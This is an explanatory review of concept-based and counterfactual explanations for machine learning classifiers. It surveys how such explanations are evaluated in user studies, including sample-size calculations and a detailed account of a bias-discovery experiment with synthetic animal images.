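# Testing concept-based and counterfactual explanations with the people who use them

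## Concept explanations, counterfactuals and their users

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms people can follow. The model is usually a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to assign a label or score to an input, such as a photograph or a loan application. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output through layers of numbers, called activations, that mean little to people. Concept-based explanations account for a prediction through properties that people can name, such as "bone spurs present". Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Some methods combine the two. People who develop these methods have mostly assumed that users will find the results helpful, an assumption that experiments can test.

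### Concepts read out of a trained model

A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in an input, such as a striped chest in a bird photograph. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a concept as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a person defines. An image classifier receives only pixel values. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a key difficulty in explaining such models, since neither pixels nor activations correspond to the categories people reason with.

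There is some evidence that pixel-level explanations fail. A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, worked out whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption, and then showed saliency maps to 50 online workers. The workers identified the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

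Kim and colleagues instead proposed the concept activation vector, which works on a trained network without changing it. To find the vector for "striped", an analyst runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, roughly "more striped" as the network encodes it. The analyst can then move a zebra picture's activations a tiny step in that direction and see whether the network's score for "zebra" goes up. The sensitivity of the score to this step is $S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$, where $a$ is the picture's activations, $v$ the concept vector and $h$ the function from that layer to the zebra score. The share of zebra pictures with $S > 0$ measures how much stripes matter to the class. Even a meaningless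 set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training (typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures) and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from one half.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) still lists the method, which is old by the field's standards, among the main ways of explaining a fixed model through concepts. Its explanations depend on the example pictures as well as on the model, which is a known weakness. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed vectors for 32 concepts from two picture collections. For the same concept in the same model, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. With a simpler concept method, "dog" came out as important for recognising a corn field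 when they used one collection but not the other.

It is also unclear how to change a single concept inside the network and see how the output responds, because a direction that tracks "narrow joint space" may track other things too. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, called concept readings of this kind "suggestive but fraught" for that reason.

### Concept bottleneck models

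Koh and colleagues built the concepts into the model instead. In a concept bottleneck model, $g$ maps the input $x$ to a list of concept values, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and $f$ maps those values to the label. The prediction is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, so it depends on the input only through the concepts. For knee X-rays, they used ten clinical findings, including joint-space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification, and $f$ predicted the grade of osteoarthritis from these. For bird photographs, the concepts were 112 attributes and the labels were 200 species. People have to annotate the concepts in the training data, but the trained model predicts them without help.

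The restriction reduced accuracy less than earlier work had suggested. On X-rays, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 3 was 0.42 for the better bottleneck models and 0.44 for a standard network. On birds, the best bottleneck model got the species wrong about 20% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

The design lets a user intervene on concepts by changing a predicted concept value, after which the model recomputes its output. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an imaging artefact can mark it as absent and look at the new grade. In Koh and colleagues' tests, correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part. The corrections came from annotations stored with the dataset, so the result shows what accurate corrections would do if someone supplied them.

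An intervention changes a value in the model without changing the knee itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which a model can use to predict arthritis even if removing the swelling would not affect the arthritis. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes correcting a predicted concept from editing the raw image until the model detects the concept. From here on, "concept intervention" refers only to correcting a predicted concept.

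### Counterfactual explanations

The standard definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from a law article, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). They wanted an explanation that a company could give to a person affected by an automated decision without publishing its algorithm. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer. The general form is that the model returned score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned $p'$ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal counterfactual is the input closest to the original that receives a different output.

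Finding it is a search problem. With the model $f$ held fixed, the original input $x$ and a target output $y'$, the search looks for the $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises an $x'$ whose output differs from the target $y'$, and the second penalises distance from the original input. In practice, the search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$.

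The choice of distance $d$ strongly affects the counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues tried ordinary squared distance on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades, and got counterfactuals in which a student's race, coded 0 or 1, became 0.3 or −0.4. They recommend dividing each feature's change by that feature's typical spread and adding up the results, because this tends to alter only a few features. Race still needs special handling to stay at 0 or 1. They also warn that the closest counterfactual isn't always the most helpful. It may involve something the person can't change, in which case several different counterfactuals may help more.

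These statements describe only the model. A higher income would reverse this lender's decision whether or not income is related to repaying loans.

### The knee X-ray example

A concept counterfactual is a counterfactual explanation whose changes are stated in concepts. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) extends the bottleneck design so that the model generates these counterfactuals itself. In a simple example from the paper, the model has two concepts, narrow joint space and bone spurs, and two possible outputs, arthritis grade 1 and grade 2.

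| Step | Narrow joint space | Bone spurs | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the X-ray | present | present | grade 2 |
| The user switches off the spurs | present | absent | grade 2 |
| The system offers a counterfactual for grade 1 | absent | present | grade 1 |

The second row is a concept intervention, in which the user picks the concept values and the model supplies the grade. Here the grade stays at 2, so it did not depend on the spurs alone. In the third row, the user picks a grade and the system supplies concept values that would produce it. The explanation is "if the joint space had not been narrow, the model would have output grade 1".

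A user with enough patience could have found the third row by trying interventions until the grade changed, and Koh and colleagues describe interventions as a way of obtaining counterfactual explanations. It hardly matters whether the user or the system finds the change when there are only two concepts. But 112 bird attributes have far too many combinations to try by hand, so a system that proposes the change saves the user a substantial part of the search.

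Radiologists grade knees on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. *Risk factors associated with knee osteoarthritis severity* describes grade 2 as definite bone spurs with *possible* narrowing of the joint space. A knee without spurs should therefore not get grade 2, and a knee with definite spurs should not drop to grade 1 because its joint space is normal. The model in the example gets both of these wrong. The counterfactual still describes the model correctly, so it would reveal a fault to someone checking the model, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a lesson about arthritis.

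Concept counterfactuals can be built without a bottleneck. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) builds them from concept activation vectors. If a network labels a picture of a zebra as an African hunting dog, the method searches for a small combination of concept vectors that would correct the label when added to the picture's activations. It isn't allowed to add a concept that the picture already has, or to push one beyond the range seen in training. The method gives each concept a score, and a large positive score for "stripes" means that more stripes would have helped the network label the picture correctly.

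### Why designers expected concepts to be easier

The case for stating counterfactuals in concepts starts from the problems with stating them in pixels. The smallest change that flips a classifier's label often alters many of a photograph's thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. Computer security researchers already knew the search for such changes as a way to fool classifiers. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged the overlap and concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until the search could be restricted to realistic ones. Dominici and colleagues argue that a pixel counterfactual either looks nearly identical to the original or scatters its edits across the whole image, and that the user is left to work out what the edits mean. A concept counterfactual, such as "joint space no longer narrow", states the change in words, so the user doesn't have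 to work it out.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to produce their own counterfactuals for handwritten digits and doodles that a classifier had got wrong. People made larger, meaningful edits rather than minimal ones, moving the image towards a typical member of the other class. This counts against the smallest-change rule for images, but it does not show that people would do well with a list of changed concepts instead of a redrawn picture.

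The advantage of concept counterfactuals began as a hypothesis, though papers often present it as a feature. Abid and colleagues list "concepts that are easy for users to understand" among the design criteria of their method. Dominici and colleagues call concept-level changes more interpretable, but their measures of counterfactual quality (whether the label flips, how many concepts change beyond the minimum, how long generation takes) need no human participants. Delaney and colleagues counted more than 100 counterfactual methods and estimated that about 7% had been properly tested on users. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) still described the evidence for concept-based approaches as very limited.

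The hypothesis could well be wrong in some cases. A concept helps only people who can find it in the image. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, participants recognised about 72% of the relevant concepts per image when the explanation used 8 concepts, and about 57% when it used 32. A radiologist will find "joint-space narrowing" more easily than a patient will.

### True of the model, understood, useful

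"Is this a good explanation?" can mean at least three things, and papers often slide from one to another.

An explanation that is true of the model is usually called faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Human judges can rate plausibility, but they can't certify faithfulness without already understanding the model. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can only test it indirectly and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

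A bottleneck may not avoid this problem. The label depends on the concept values by construction, but the number that stands for "bone spurs" can also carry other information about the image. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that this leakage undermines both the explanation and the interventions, because a user who switches off the spurs may also be switching off something else. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) replies that some leakage is necessary for accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, and that interventions can still work if they leave the leaked information in place. The dispute is not settled. For now, it seems sensible to follow *ConceptSMILE* (2026) and treat a readable concept explanation as a claim to audit. Jacovi and Goldberg had given the same advice about any model advertised as inherently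 interpretable.

Another question is whether the explanation helps people understand the model. In the knee example, a person who understands the counterfactual should expect the model to assign grade 1 to the next X-ray with spurs and a normal joint space. A complete table of how 112 attributes combine would be faithful but wouldn't help most readers understand the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) combines this question with the previous one by defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model on related inputs. This definition gives a practical test, but an explanation could fail it either because it was false or because the observer couldn't use it even though it was true. For concept methods that work on a trained model and discover their own concepts, *ConSim* (2025) notes that evaluations typically look at faithfulness and complexity, which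 leaves understanding mostly unexamined.

An explanation is useful if people do some task better with it than without it, so it can be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

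Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make this last question precise. They treat an explanation as a signal and value it by how much it improves performance on a stated decision task, such as whether to order a biopsy. They prove that a perfectly rational decision-maker who had the input and the prediction would gain nothing from an explanation, because it is computed from those two and adds no information to them. Any benefit to real people must therefore come from their limits, such as overlooking things in an X-ray that an explanation might bring out. The size of that benefit depends on the person and the task, and measuring it takes an experiment in which some people get the explanation and others don't.

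The intended users vary. Wachter and colleagues wrote for the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it or get a different result next time. Koh and colleagues had in mind a radiologist working with the model, while Abid and colleagues wrote for a practitioner trying to find out why a model fails.

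## How explanations are tested with people

An experiment on explanations needs participants, a task, and something to compare the explanation with. The usual scheme for sorting such experiments, from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), has three levels that differ in how closely the participants and the task resemble real use.

### Real users, lay people or nobody

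At the application-grounded level, the intended users do the real task or a shortened version of it. For the knee model, radiologists would grade X-rays with its help. This gives strong evidence because it tests the system's intended use, but specialists' time is expensive. At the human-grounded level, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. These studies cost less, so they can have larger samples, and they suit general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under time pressure. At the functionally-grounded level, researchers use no participants and compute an automatic metric, such as the number of features that a counterfactual changes.

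Doshi-Velez and Kim thought automatic metrics were most appropriate for kinds of explanation already validated in experiments with people, though they also accepted metrics for immature methods and where an experiment would be unethical. For counterfactuals, that validation seems doubtful. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that the standard metrics correlate only weakly with people's ratings, and that the correlations depend strongly on the dataset.

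The boundary between human-grounded and application-grounded evaluation is blurry. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports one study of each kind. In the human-grounded study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a concept bottleneck model as adviser. In the application-grounded study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions, but they judged ten photographs from a research dataset and did not examine patients.

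### What each task can show

The easiest tasks only check whether people can recognise a concept. Some methods discover concepts automatically as unnamed groups of image patches, so somebody has to check that the patches in a group have something in common. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) gave 72 people 18 questions each. Participants picked the image that best represented a concept, found the image that didn't belong among images of a single concept, or named a set of images. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) highlighted a concept in a photograph and had 58 people match it to one of five candidates. They chose correctly 72% of the time with the new method's concepts and 58% with an older method's, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

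These results show that people can recognise the concepts, but not that anyone learned anything about the model, because a person can tell stripes from spots without knowing what the model does with stripes. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) call tasks of this kind an oversimplification for that reason in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, since a concept that nobody can recognise won't explain much. Doshi-Velez and Kim did count the intruder test as a test of understanding, but in their version people have to tell the model's true output from a corrupted one.

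In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on new inputs after seeing explanations. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, including its mistakes. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes two experiments by Warren and colleagues, with over 330 participants, in which people predicted better with counterfactual explanations than with causal explanations or none. (These were ordinary counterfactuals, not concept counterfactuals.)

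Forward simulation is the most direct test of understanding, but it is easy to set up badly. If a bird classifier is right 90% of the time, a birdwatcher who ignores the explanations and correctly names the species will also predict 90% of its outputs. The test therefore needs plenty of inputs that the model gets wrong. Showing participants the explanation of the test input, as in Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the task, may also give the answer away, for example if it lists "striped chest" as strong support for one species. The task is also hard, and Sixt and colleagues point to an earlier study in which participants' accuracy stayed low. A low score can mean either that the explanations were useless or that nobody could have done the task.

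Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. This seems the natural test for counterfactual explanations, but the explanation may already contain the answer. Someone who has just read "if the joint space had not been narrow, the model would have output grade 1" can answer for that X-ray by repeating the sentence, so testing whether they understood the rule requires a question about another X-ray.

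In a bias discovery test, people judge which attributes a model relies on, and researchers score their answers against a known ground truth. Sixt and colleagues obtained the ground truth by generating pictures of abstract animals, which let them change one attribute at a time and measure how much the model's output changed. The task suits lay people and still concerns the model's actual behaviour. Its weakness is that ordinary photographs don't come with such a ground truth. Participants also rate attributes from a list, so the test can't show whether they would have thought to look at the background colour unprompted.

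In an assisted-decision task, people make the decision themselves with the model's help, and they are scored on how often they are right. An explanation's usefulness is measured by how much it improves that score. Bogani and colleagues showed each participant eight items that the model had classified correctly and two that it had got wrong. They needed the wrong ones to measure overreliance, which means following the model when it is wrong. They also gave no feedback on answers, partly to keep people from learning the task as they went.

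People can make better decisions without understanding the model better, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system with its random punctuation showed. They can also do so without learning the task. Bogani and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which people played a game alone, then with concept-based explanations, then alone again. Comparing the two solo rounds measures what people learned from the explanations, rather than how much the explanations helped while they were available. *Clarity* (2026) used a narrower task, in which participants saw only the concepts behind a prediction, coloured green if they supported it and red if they opposed it, and judged whether the model was correct.

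Rating scales measure perceived usefulness, which is how useful, satisfying or clear people say an explanation is. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024), 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on eight scales, including feasibility, completeness and trust. Every pair of scales correlated significantly except complexity and fairness. Domnich and colleagues think people probably judged each explanation as a whole, in which case the eight scales provide far fewer than eight independent measurements.

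Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to fine-grained ratings because people disagree about what each step on the scale means. They instead showed people pairs of image patches and asked them to choose the better one. This avoids the disagreement about scales but only ranks the explanations, so the preferred one may still be bad.

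A more basic problem is that people sometimes rate things they can't observe. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), volunteers saw explanations from concept bottleneck models and said whether they agreed that there was a clear causal relationship between explanation and prediction. That is a question about faithfulness, which they had no way to check. The models had classified every image correctly, so the volunteers never saw an explanation of a mistake. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) separates users' perceptions from the properties that researchers can compute, which seems right.

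Asking participants for an overall verdict on a model may be no better. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

Interviews can reveal problems that a questionnaire didn't anticipate, such as a misread colour code or a question that the explanation doesn't answer, but they can't measure how much an explanation improves performance. They are also rare, at least for saliency maps. Of 68 user studies in *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), 65 were experiments and two were interviews. Open questions in an experiment can reveal some of the same problems. Sixt and colleagues had participants justify their answers in writing, and the justifications revealed usability problems with every explanation they tested.

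### What to compare the explanation with

Suppose people classify 70% of birds correctly on their own and 80% when they see the model's label and its concepts. The label alone could account for the whole improvement. Adding a group with label-only support, which sees the prediction without any explanation, would test this. If that group also reaches 80%, the concepts did not improve accuracy. Each of the common comparison conditions rules out a different alternative cause of the improvement.

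| Comparison condition | What participants get | What the experiment can't show without it |
|---|---|---|
| No support | the input alone | whether people do better with the model than without it |
| Label-only support | the input and the prediction | whether the explanation adds anything to the prediction |
| Raw examples | a set of inputs with the model's outputs | whether the explanation beats simply looking at what the model does |
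| Explanation without interaction | the prediction and fixed concept values | whether changing concepts helps more than reading them |

Bogani and colleagues used all of these except raw examples. Raw examples matter most in tests of understanding, because anyone with access to a model can already look through its outputs. Sixt and colleagues presented them as a grid of 50 images, sorted by how certain the model was of each class. They showed the same number of images with every explanation, so that no group had more to look at. Ramaswamy and colleagues used ten example images per class.

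Furby and colleagues' studies lack some comparison conditions, which limits what they can show. The Blackjack study had no unaided group, although each participant played one game before the model was switched on, so it provides little evidence of whether the model's advice helped. In the dermatology study, every doctor could see and change the concepts. Bogani and colleagues point out that its results can't separate the effects of the model's support, the explanations and the interventions.

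Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, found that many user studies of counterfactuals compare them with giving no explanation. Such a study can show that counterfactuals help, but not whether an elaborate new method produces better ones than a simple old method. The choice of baseline also matters. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found papers whose baseline explanation was plainly worse, with grammatical errors or logical flaws. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a much tougher comparison, with explanations that people wrote.

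Researchers can also give every participant all the conditions in turn, as Elisha and colleagues did. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, so researchers need fewer participants. But whatever someone learns in one condition carries over to the next. Randomising the order spreads this effect evenly but doesn't remove it, so separate groups are usually safer for a test of understanding.

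### How many people are enough

The answer depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Take a label-only group that is right 80% of the time and an explanation group that is right 85% of the time. The usual standards are a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, called the power of the test. The number of judgements needed in each group is

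$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{(0.85 - 0.80)^2} \approx 900$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two standards.

This treats the judgements as independent, which they aren't if each person makes ten of them, because some people are better at the task than others. If any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement grows by a factor of $1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.05 = 1.45$, to about 1,300 judgements, or 130 people, per group. An experiment with four groups has six pairs to compare. The standard Bonferroni correction holds the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the requirement to about 200 people per group.

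Furby and colleagues had 13 people in each Blackjack group. Longer play would have added information, but with the same assumed correlation, a group's judgements could never be equivalent to more than $13 / 0.05 = 260$ independent ones. Even at that limit, a comparison of two such groups could reliably detect a rise from 80% only if it reached about 89%.

Bogani and colleagues had 85 to 95 people per group, each making ten judgements, which is enough to detect a rise from 80% to about 86% in a single comparison. They set their minimum of 85 by simulating the more complicated analysis they planned. Differences in overreliance are harder to detect, because only two of the ten items were model errors. If one group resisted those errors 60% of the time, another would have to reach about 74% for the experiment to detect the difference reliably. A study of this size can therefore find no significant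 difference even when there is an effect that would matter in practice, and the same finding from a study with 13 people per group is very weak evidence that there is no effect.

### Checks, exclusions and fixed plans

Online participants are cheap, but some click through without reading. An attention check, such as an instruction hidden in the text, catches these people. A comprehension check tests whether someone understands the task and how to read the explanation. Without a comprehension check, a poor result may reflect bad instructions. Davoodi and colleagues required workers to pass a qualification test, then hid two pairs with an obvious answer among every ten pairs.

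Pilot studies reveal many of these problems earlier. Sixt and colleagues ran more than ten pilots. Domnich and colleagues renamed two of their scales after a pilot with 15 volunteers, and Ramaswamy and colleagues halved the number of images for their longest explanations because the full set was overwhelming. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports a survey on explanations that included a concept-based method. It urges researchers to run at least a small pilot and warns against relying on simple satisfaction questionnaires.

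One risk of removing people who fail the checks is that a check may overlap with what the study measures. Domnich and colleagues flagged anyone who rated a change in place of birth as feasible advice. Such a rating is a reasonable sign of carelessness, but it is also an answer to one of the survey's questions. They reduced this risk by combining several criteria, and removed only ten people.

Uneven exclusions across groups pose a more serious risk. In Bogani and colleagues' bird study, 196 of 551 participants failed an attention check, and 130 of these were in the group without AI support. The checks were instructions embedded in the interface, and Bogani and colleagues suspect that people who weren't used to reading text there overlooked them. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but if the group without AI support loses far more people than the others, those who remain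 in it may be unusually careful. This would make the benefit of AI support look smaller than it is.

Bogani and colleagues stopped assigning people fully at random after the first 400 so that they could fill the depleted group. Their results held when they analysed only those 400, so the change in assignment doesn't explain them. The exclusions could still have skewed the results, since they affected the first 400 too. It would be useful to also analyse everyone who was assigned to a group, including those excluded for carelessness.

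Excluding participants because of how they used the explanation is also risky. In Bogani and colleagues' studies, about a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them means comparing the keener members of one group with all the members of another.

Preregistration guards against choosing exclusion rules after seeing the results. Researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data, so readers can tell planned comparisons from ones found afterwards. This matters here because a study with four groups, several outcomes and optional exclusions offers dozens of comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance.

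### How often anyone runs such tests

Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 counterfactual methods in 2021 and reported user tests for 21% of them, but their text also gives a figure of 25 papers, so the count is approximate. Only seven papers met the stricter standard of comparing one method with another in a user study, which is the source of the 7% that Delaney and colleagues cite. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) covered just over 300 papers on explanation methods in general, from 2014 to 2020. About one in five evaluated its method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

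Newer counts are lower, though they measure different things. Suh and colleagues searched a database of 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 128, or 0.7%, that tested explanations with people. Their search only found papers that mentioned human testing in the title or abstract, so it must have missed user studies mentioned only in the main text. They point out that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would still be only 7%.

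Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from the three main machine learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 11% of the papers included user studies. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25, so the 11% figure could be off by a few points. The analysis did not cover human–computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

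Concept-based explanations were the most common topic in that survey, at 31% of papers. The survey doesn't report how many of those papers included a user study, so there is no firm rate of user testing for concept-based methods. In 2025, Furby and colleagues described their experiments as the first in which people worked on a task together with a concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues had introduced these models five years earlier, with claims about collaboration between people and models.

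Existing tests vary a lot in quality. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and in many, participants only answered yes or no when asked whether they found the method explainable.

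## Experiments on understanding a model and finding its biases

The bias discovery experiment by Sixt and colleagues is probably the best existing test of whether explanations help people understand an image classifier. The right answer was known, and the experiment compared explanations with simply looking at the model's outputs. Some participants saw concepts and others saw counterfactuals, but none saw a concept counterfactual.

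### Two animals with planted biases

Sixt and colleagues needed to control every attribute of their pictures to know the right answer. An existing dataset with planted biases was made by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. *Two4Two* (2021), the first paper on their own dataset, rejects that approach because the results look artificial and participants would immediately suspect the background.

Their program instead draws two abstract animals, called Peeky and Stretchy. Each consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs always extends outwards. The other pair sits towards the middle of the body in a Peeky and further out in a Stretchy, and a number from 0 to 1 gives its position. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally likely, so even a classifier that measures the leg position perfectly needs other clues to tell them apart.

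Sixt and colleagues planted two such clues. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour gave information that the legs didn't. Block shape was related to the class only where the legs already made the class clear. There, Peekies had mostly cubes and Stretchies had mostly rounded blocks. Background colour and body posture were unrelated to the class.

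A bias in the pictures doesn't guarantee a bias in the model, so they also tested the trained model, one attribute at a time. Changing the legs flipped 42% of predictions, while changing the colour flipped 7%, the shape 4% and the background just under 3%. They then fitted a straight line to see how well the change in an attribute predicted the change in the model's score. The line accounted for 93% of the variation for legs, 75% for colour, 31% for shape and about 1% for background. They therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

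Participants who called the background relevant got the question wrong, even though the background did affect the model's score. A new background typically moved the score almost as much as a new shape did (0.52 against 0.58), but unlike the shape, it pushed the score in no consistent direction.

### Three ways of showing the model

The classifier was an invertible neural network, which can also run backwards, from its internal features to a picture. It turns a picture $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$ and computes a score $f(x) = w^\top z + b$, which decides between the two animals. To make a counterfactual, Sixt and colleagues moved the features along the weight vector $w$ and ran the network backwards:

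$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

The new score is $w^\top(z + \alpha w) + b$, which differs from the old one by $\alpha\, w^\top w$, so they could choose the step $\alpha$ to reach any score. The method needs no separate image generator, which could have introduced its own biases into the pictures. Each row of the display showed one animal changing gradually from a confident Peeky to a confident Stretchy. Participants had to work out for themselves which attributes had changed.

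For the concept group, an automatic method broke the activations at one layer of the same network into ten components. Sixt and colleagues kept the five that correlated best with the score. Participants saw each component as a set of example pictures with a region highlighted. The components had no names, so the experiment also tested whether people could recognise them as concepts.

The third group saw only the grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's certainty. In a first study of 43 participants with usable data, 86% identified the legs using this grid but only 49% identified the colour bias, so a better explanation could still improve on it. Sixt and colleagues predicted in advance that participants would do better with counterfactuals than with the grid, and worse with concepts.

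### What people found

The main study had 240 participants, 80 in each group. All had an academic degree and received a bonus for every correct answer. They marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model and justified each answer in writing. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get 50% right.

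| Attribute | Relevant to the model? | Counterfactuals | Image grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | yes | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | yes | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | no | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | no | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 84.5 | 80.8 | about 32 |

Counterfactuals had no significant advantage over the grid. With groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points (if each person's five answers are independent), so it may have missed a modest benefit. Counterfactuals seem to have helped with some attributes and hurt with others. Everyone who saw them recognised that the legs mattered, and the colour bias was easier to find, but more people wrongly thought the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons by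 attribute, and the evidence for colour and background is only moderately strong, so I think the pattern is likely but not established.

The participants' written answers show why they had trouble judging whether the background was relevant. The counterfactual pictures changed the background slightly, even though it didn't matter in any consistent way. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure the attributes, and it found an average change of 0.045 in the background, compared with 0.44 for colour and 0.66 for legs. A counterfactual picture shows every change, so viewers have to decide which ones matter. Of the 21 participants who wrote that they had noticed a change in the background, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and 9 dismissed the change as too small.

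The study excluded 21 people from the concept group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 9 from the grid group. Removing people who misunderstood the task should raise a group's score, so the exclusions don't explain the concept group's poor result. But they may have raised the counterfactual group's score relative to the grid group's.

### Why concepts did worse than guessing

People who learn nothing from an explanation should score about 50% on this task, so a score of 32% means that something led people to the wrong answers. The concept group's answers were close to the reverse of the truth, with 81% calling the background relevant and 68% posture, but only 46% the legs, 32% colour and 32% shape.

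The participants' reasons suggest that the highlighting affected their answers. Many expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and in every picture. One wrote that if leg position mattered, the system should have highlighted just the legs and the ends of the spine, but every picture had at least the whole animal highlighted. Others noticed that a highlighted animal could indicate that colour, shape or rotation mattered, since all three occupy the same pixels. Some participants, especially in this group, counted how often a highlight seemed to support an attribute.

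In all three groups, some participants reasoned that if colour mattered, every Peeky would be blue, so they ruled colour out when they saw red ones. Most of them missed the colour bias. Participants who thought in terms of likelihood ("more likely to be blue") coped better with the exceptions.

Other evidence suggests that a poor explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 online participants, who studied a classifier's predictions on a few images and then predicted its output on seven new ones. A control group received uninformative explanations, to check whether having something extra to look at was enough to help. This group's predictions were worse than those of people who received no explanation.

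The result may count against only one discovery method and one display, rather than concept explanations in general. The components' correlations with the model's score were only 0.21 to 0.34, so even someone who read them perfectly would have learned little about the model. Sixt and colleagues had also designed the animals to be hard for methods that highlight regions, and they acknowledge that the best display for each method remains an open question. A list of named concepts that included "blue animal" would have made the colour question much easier.

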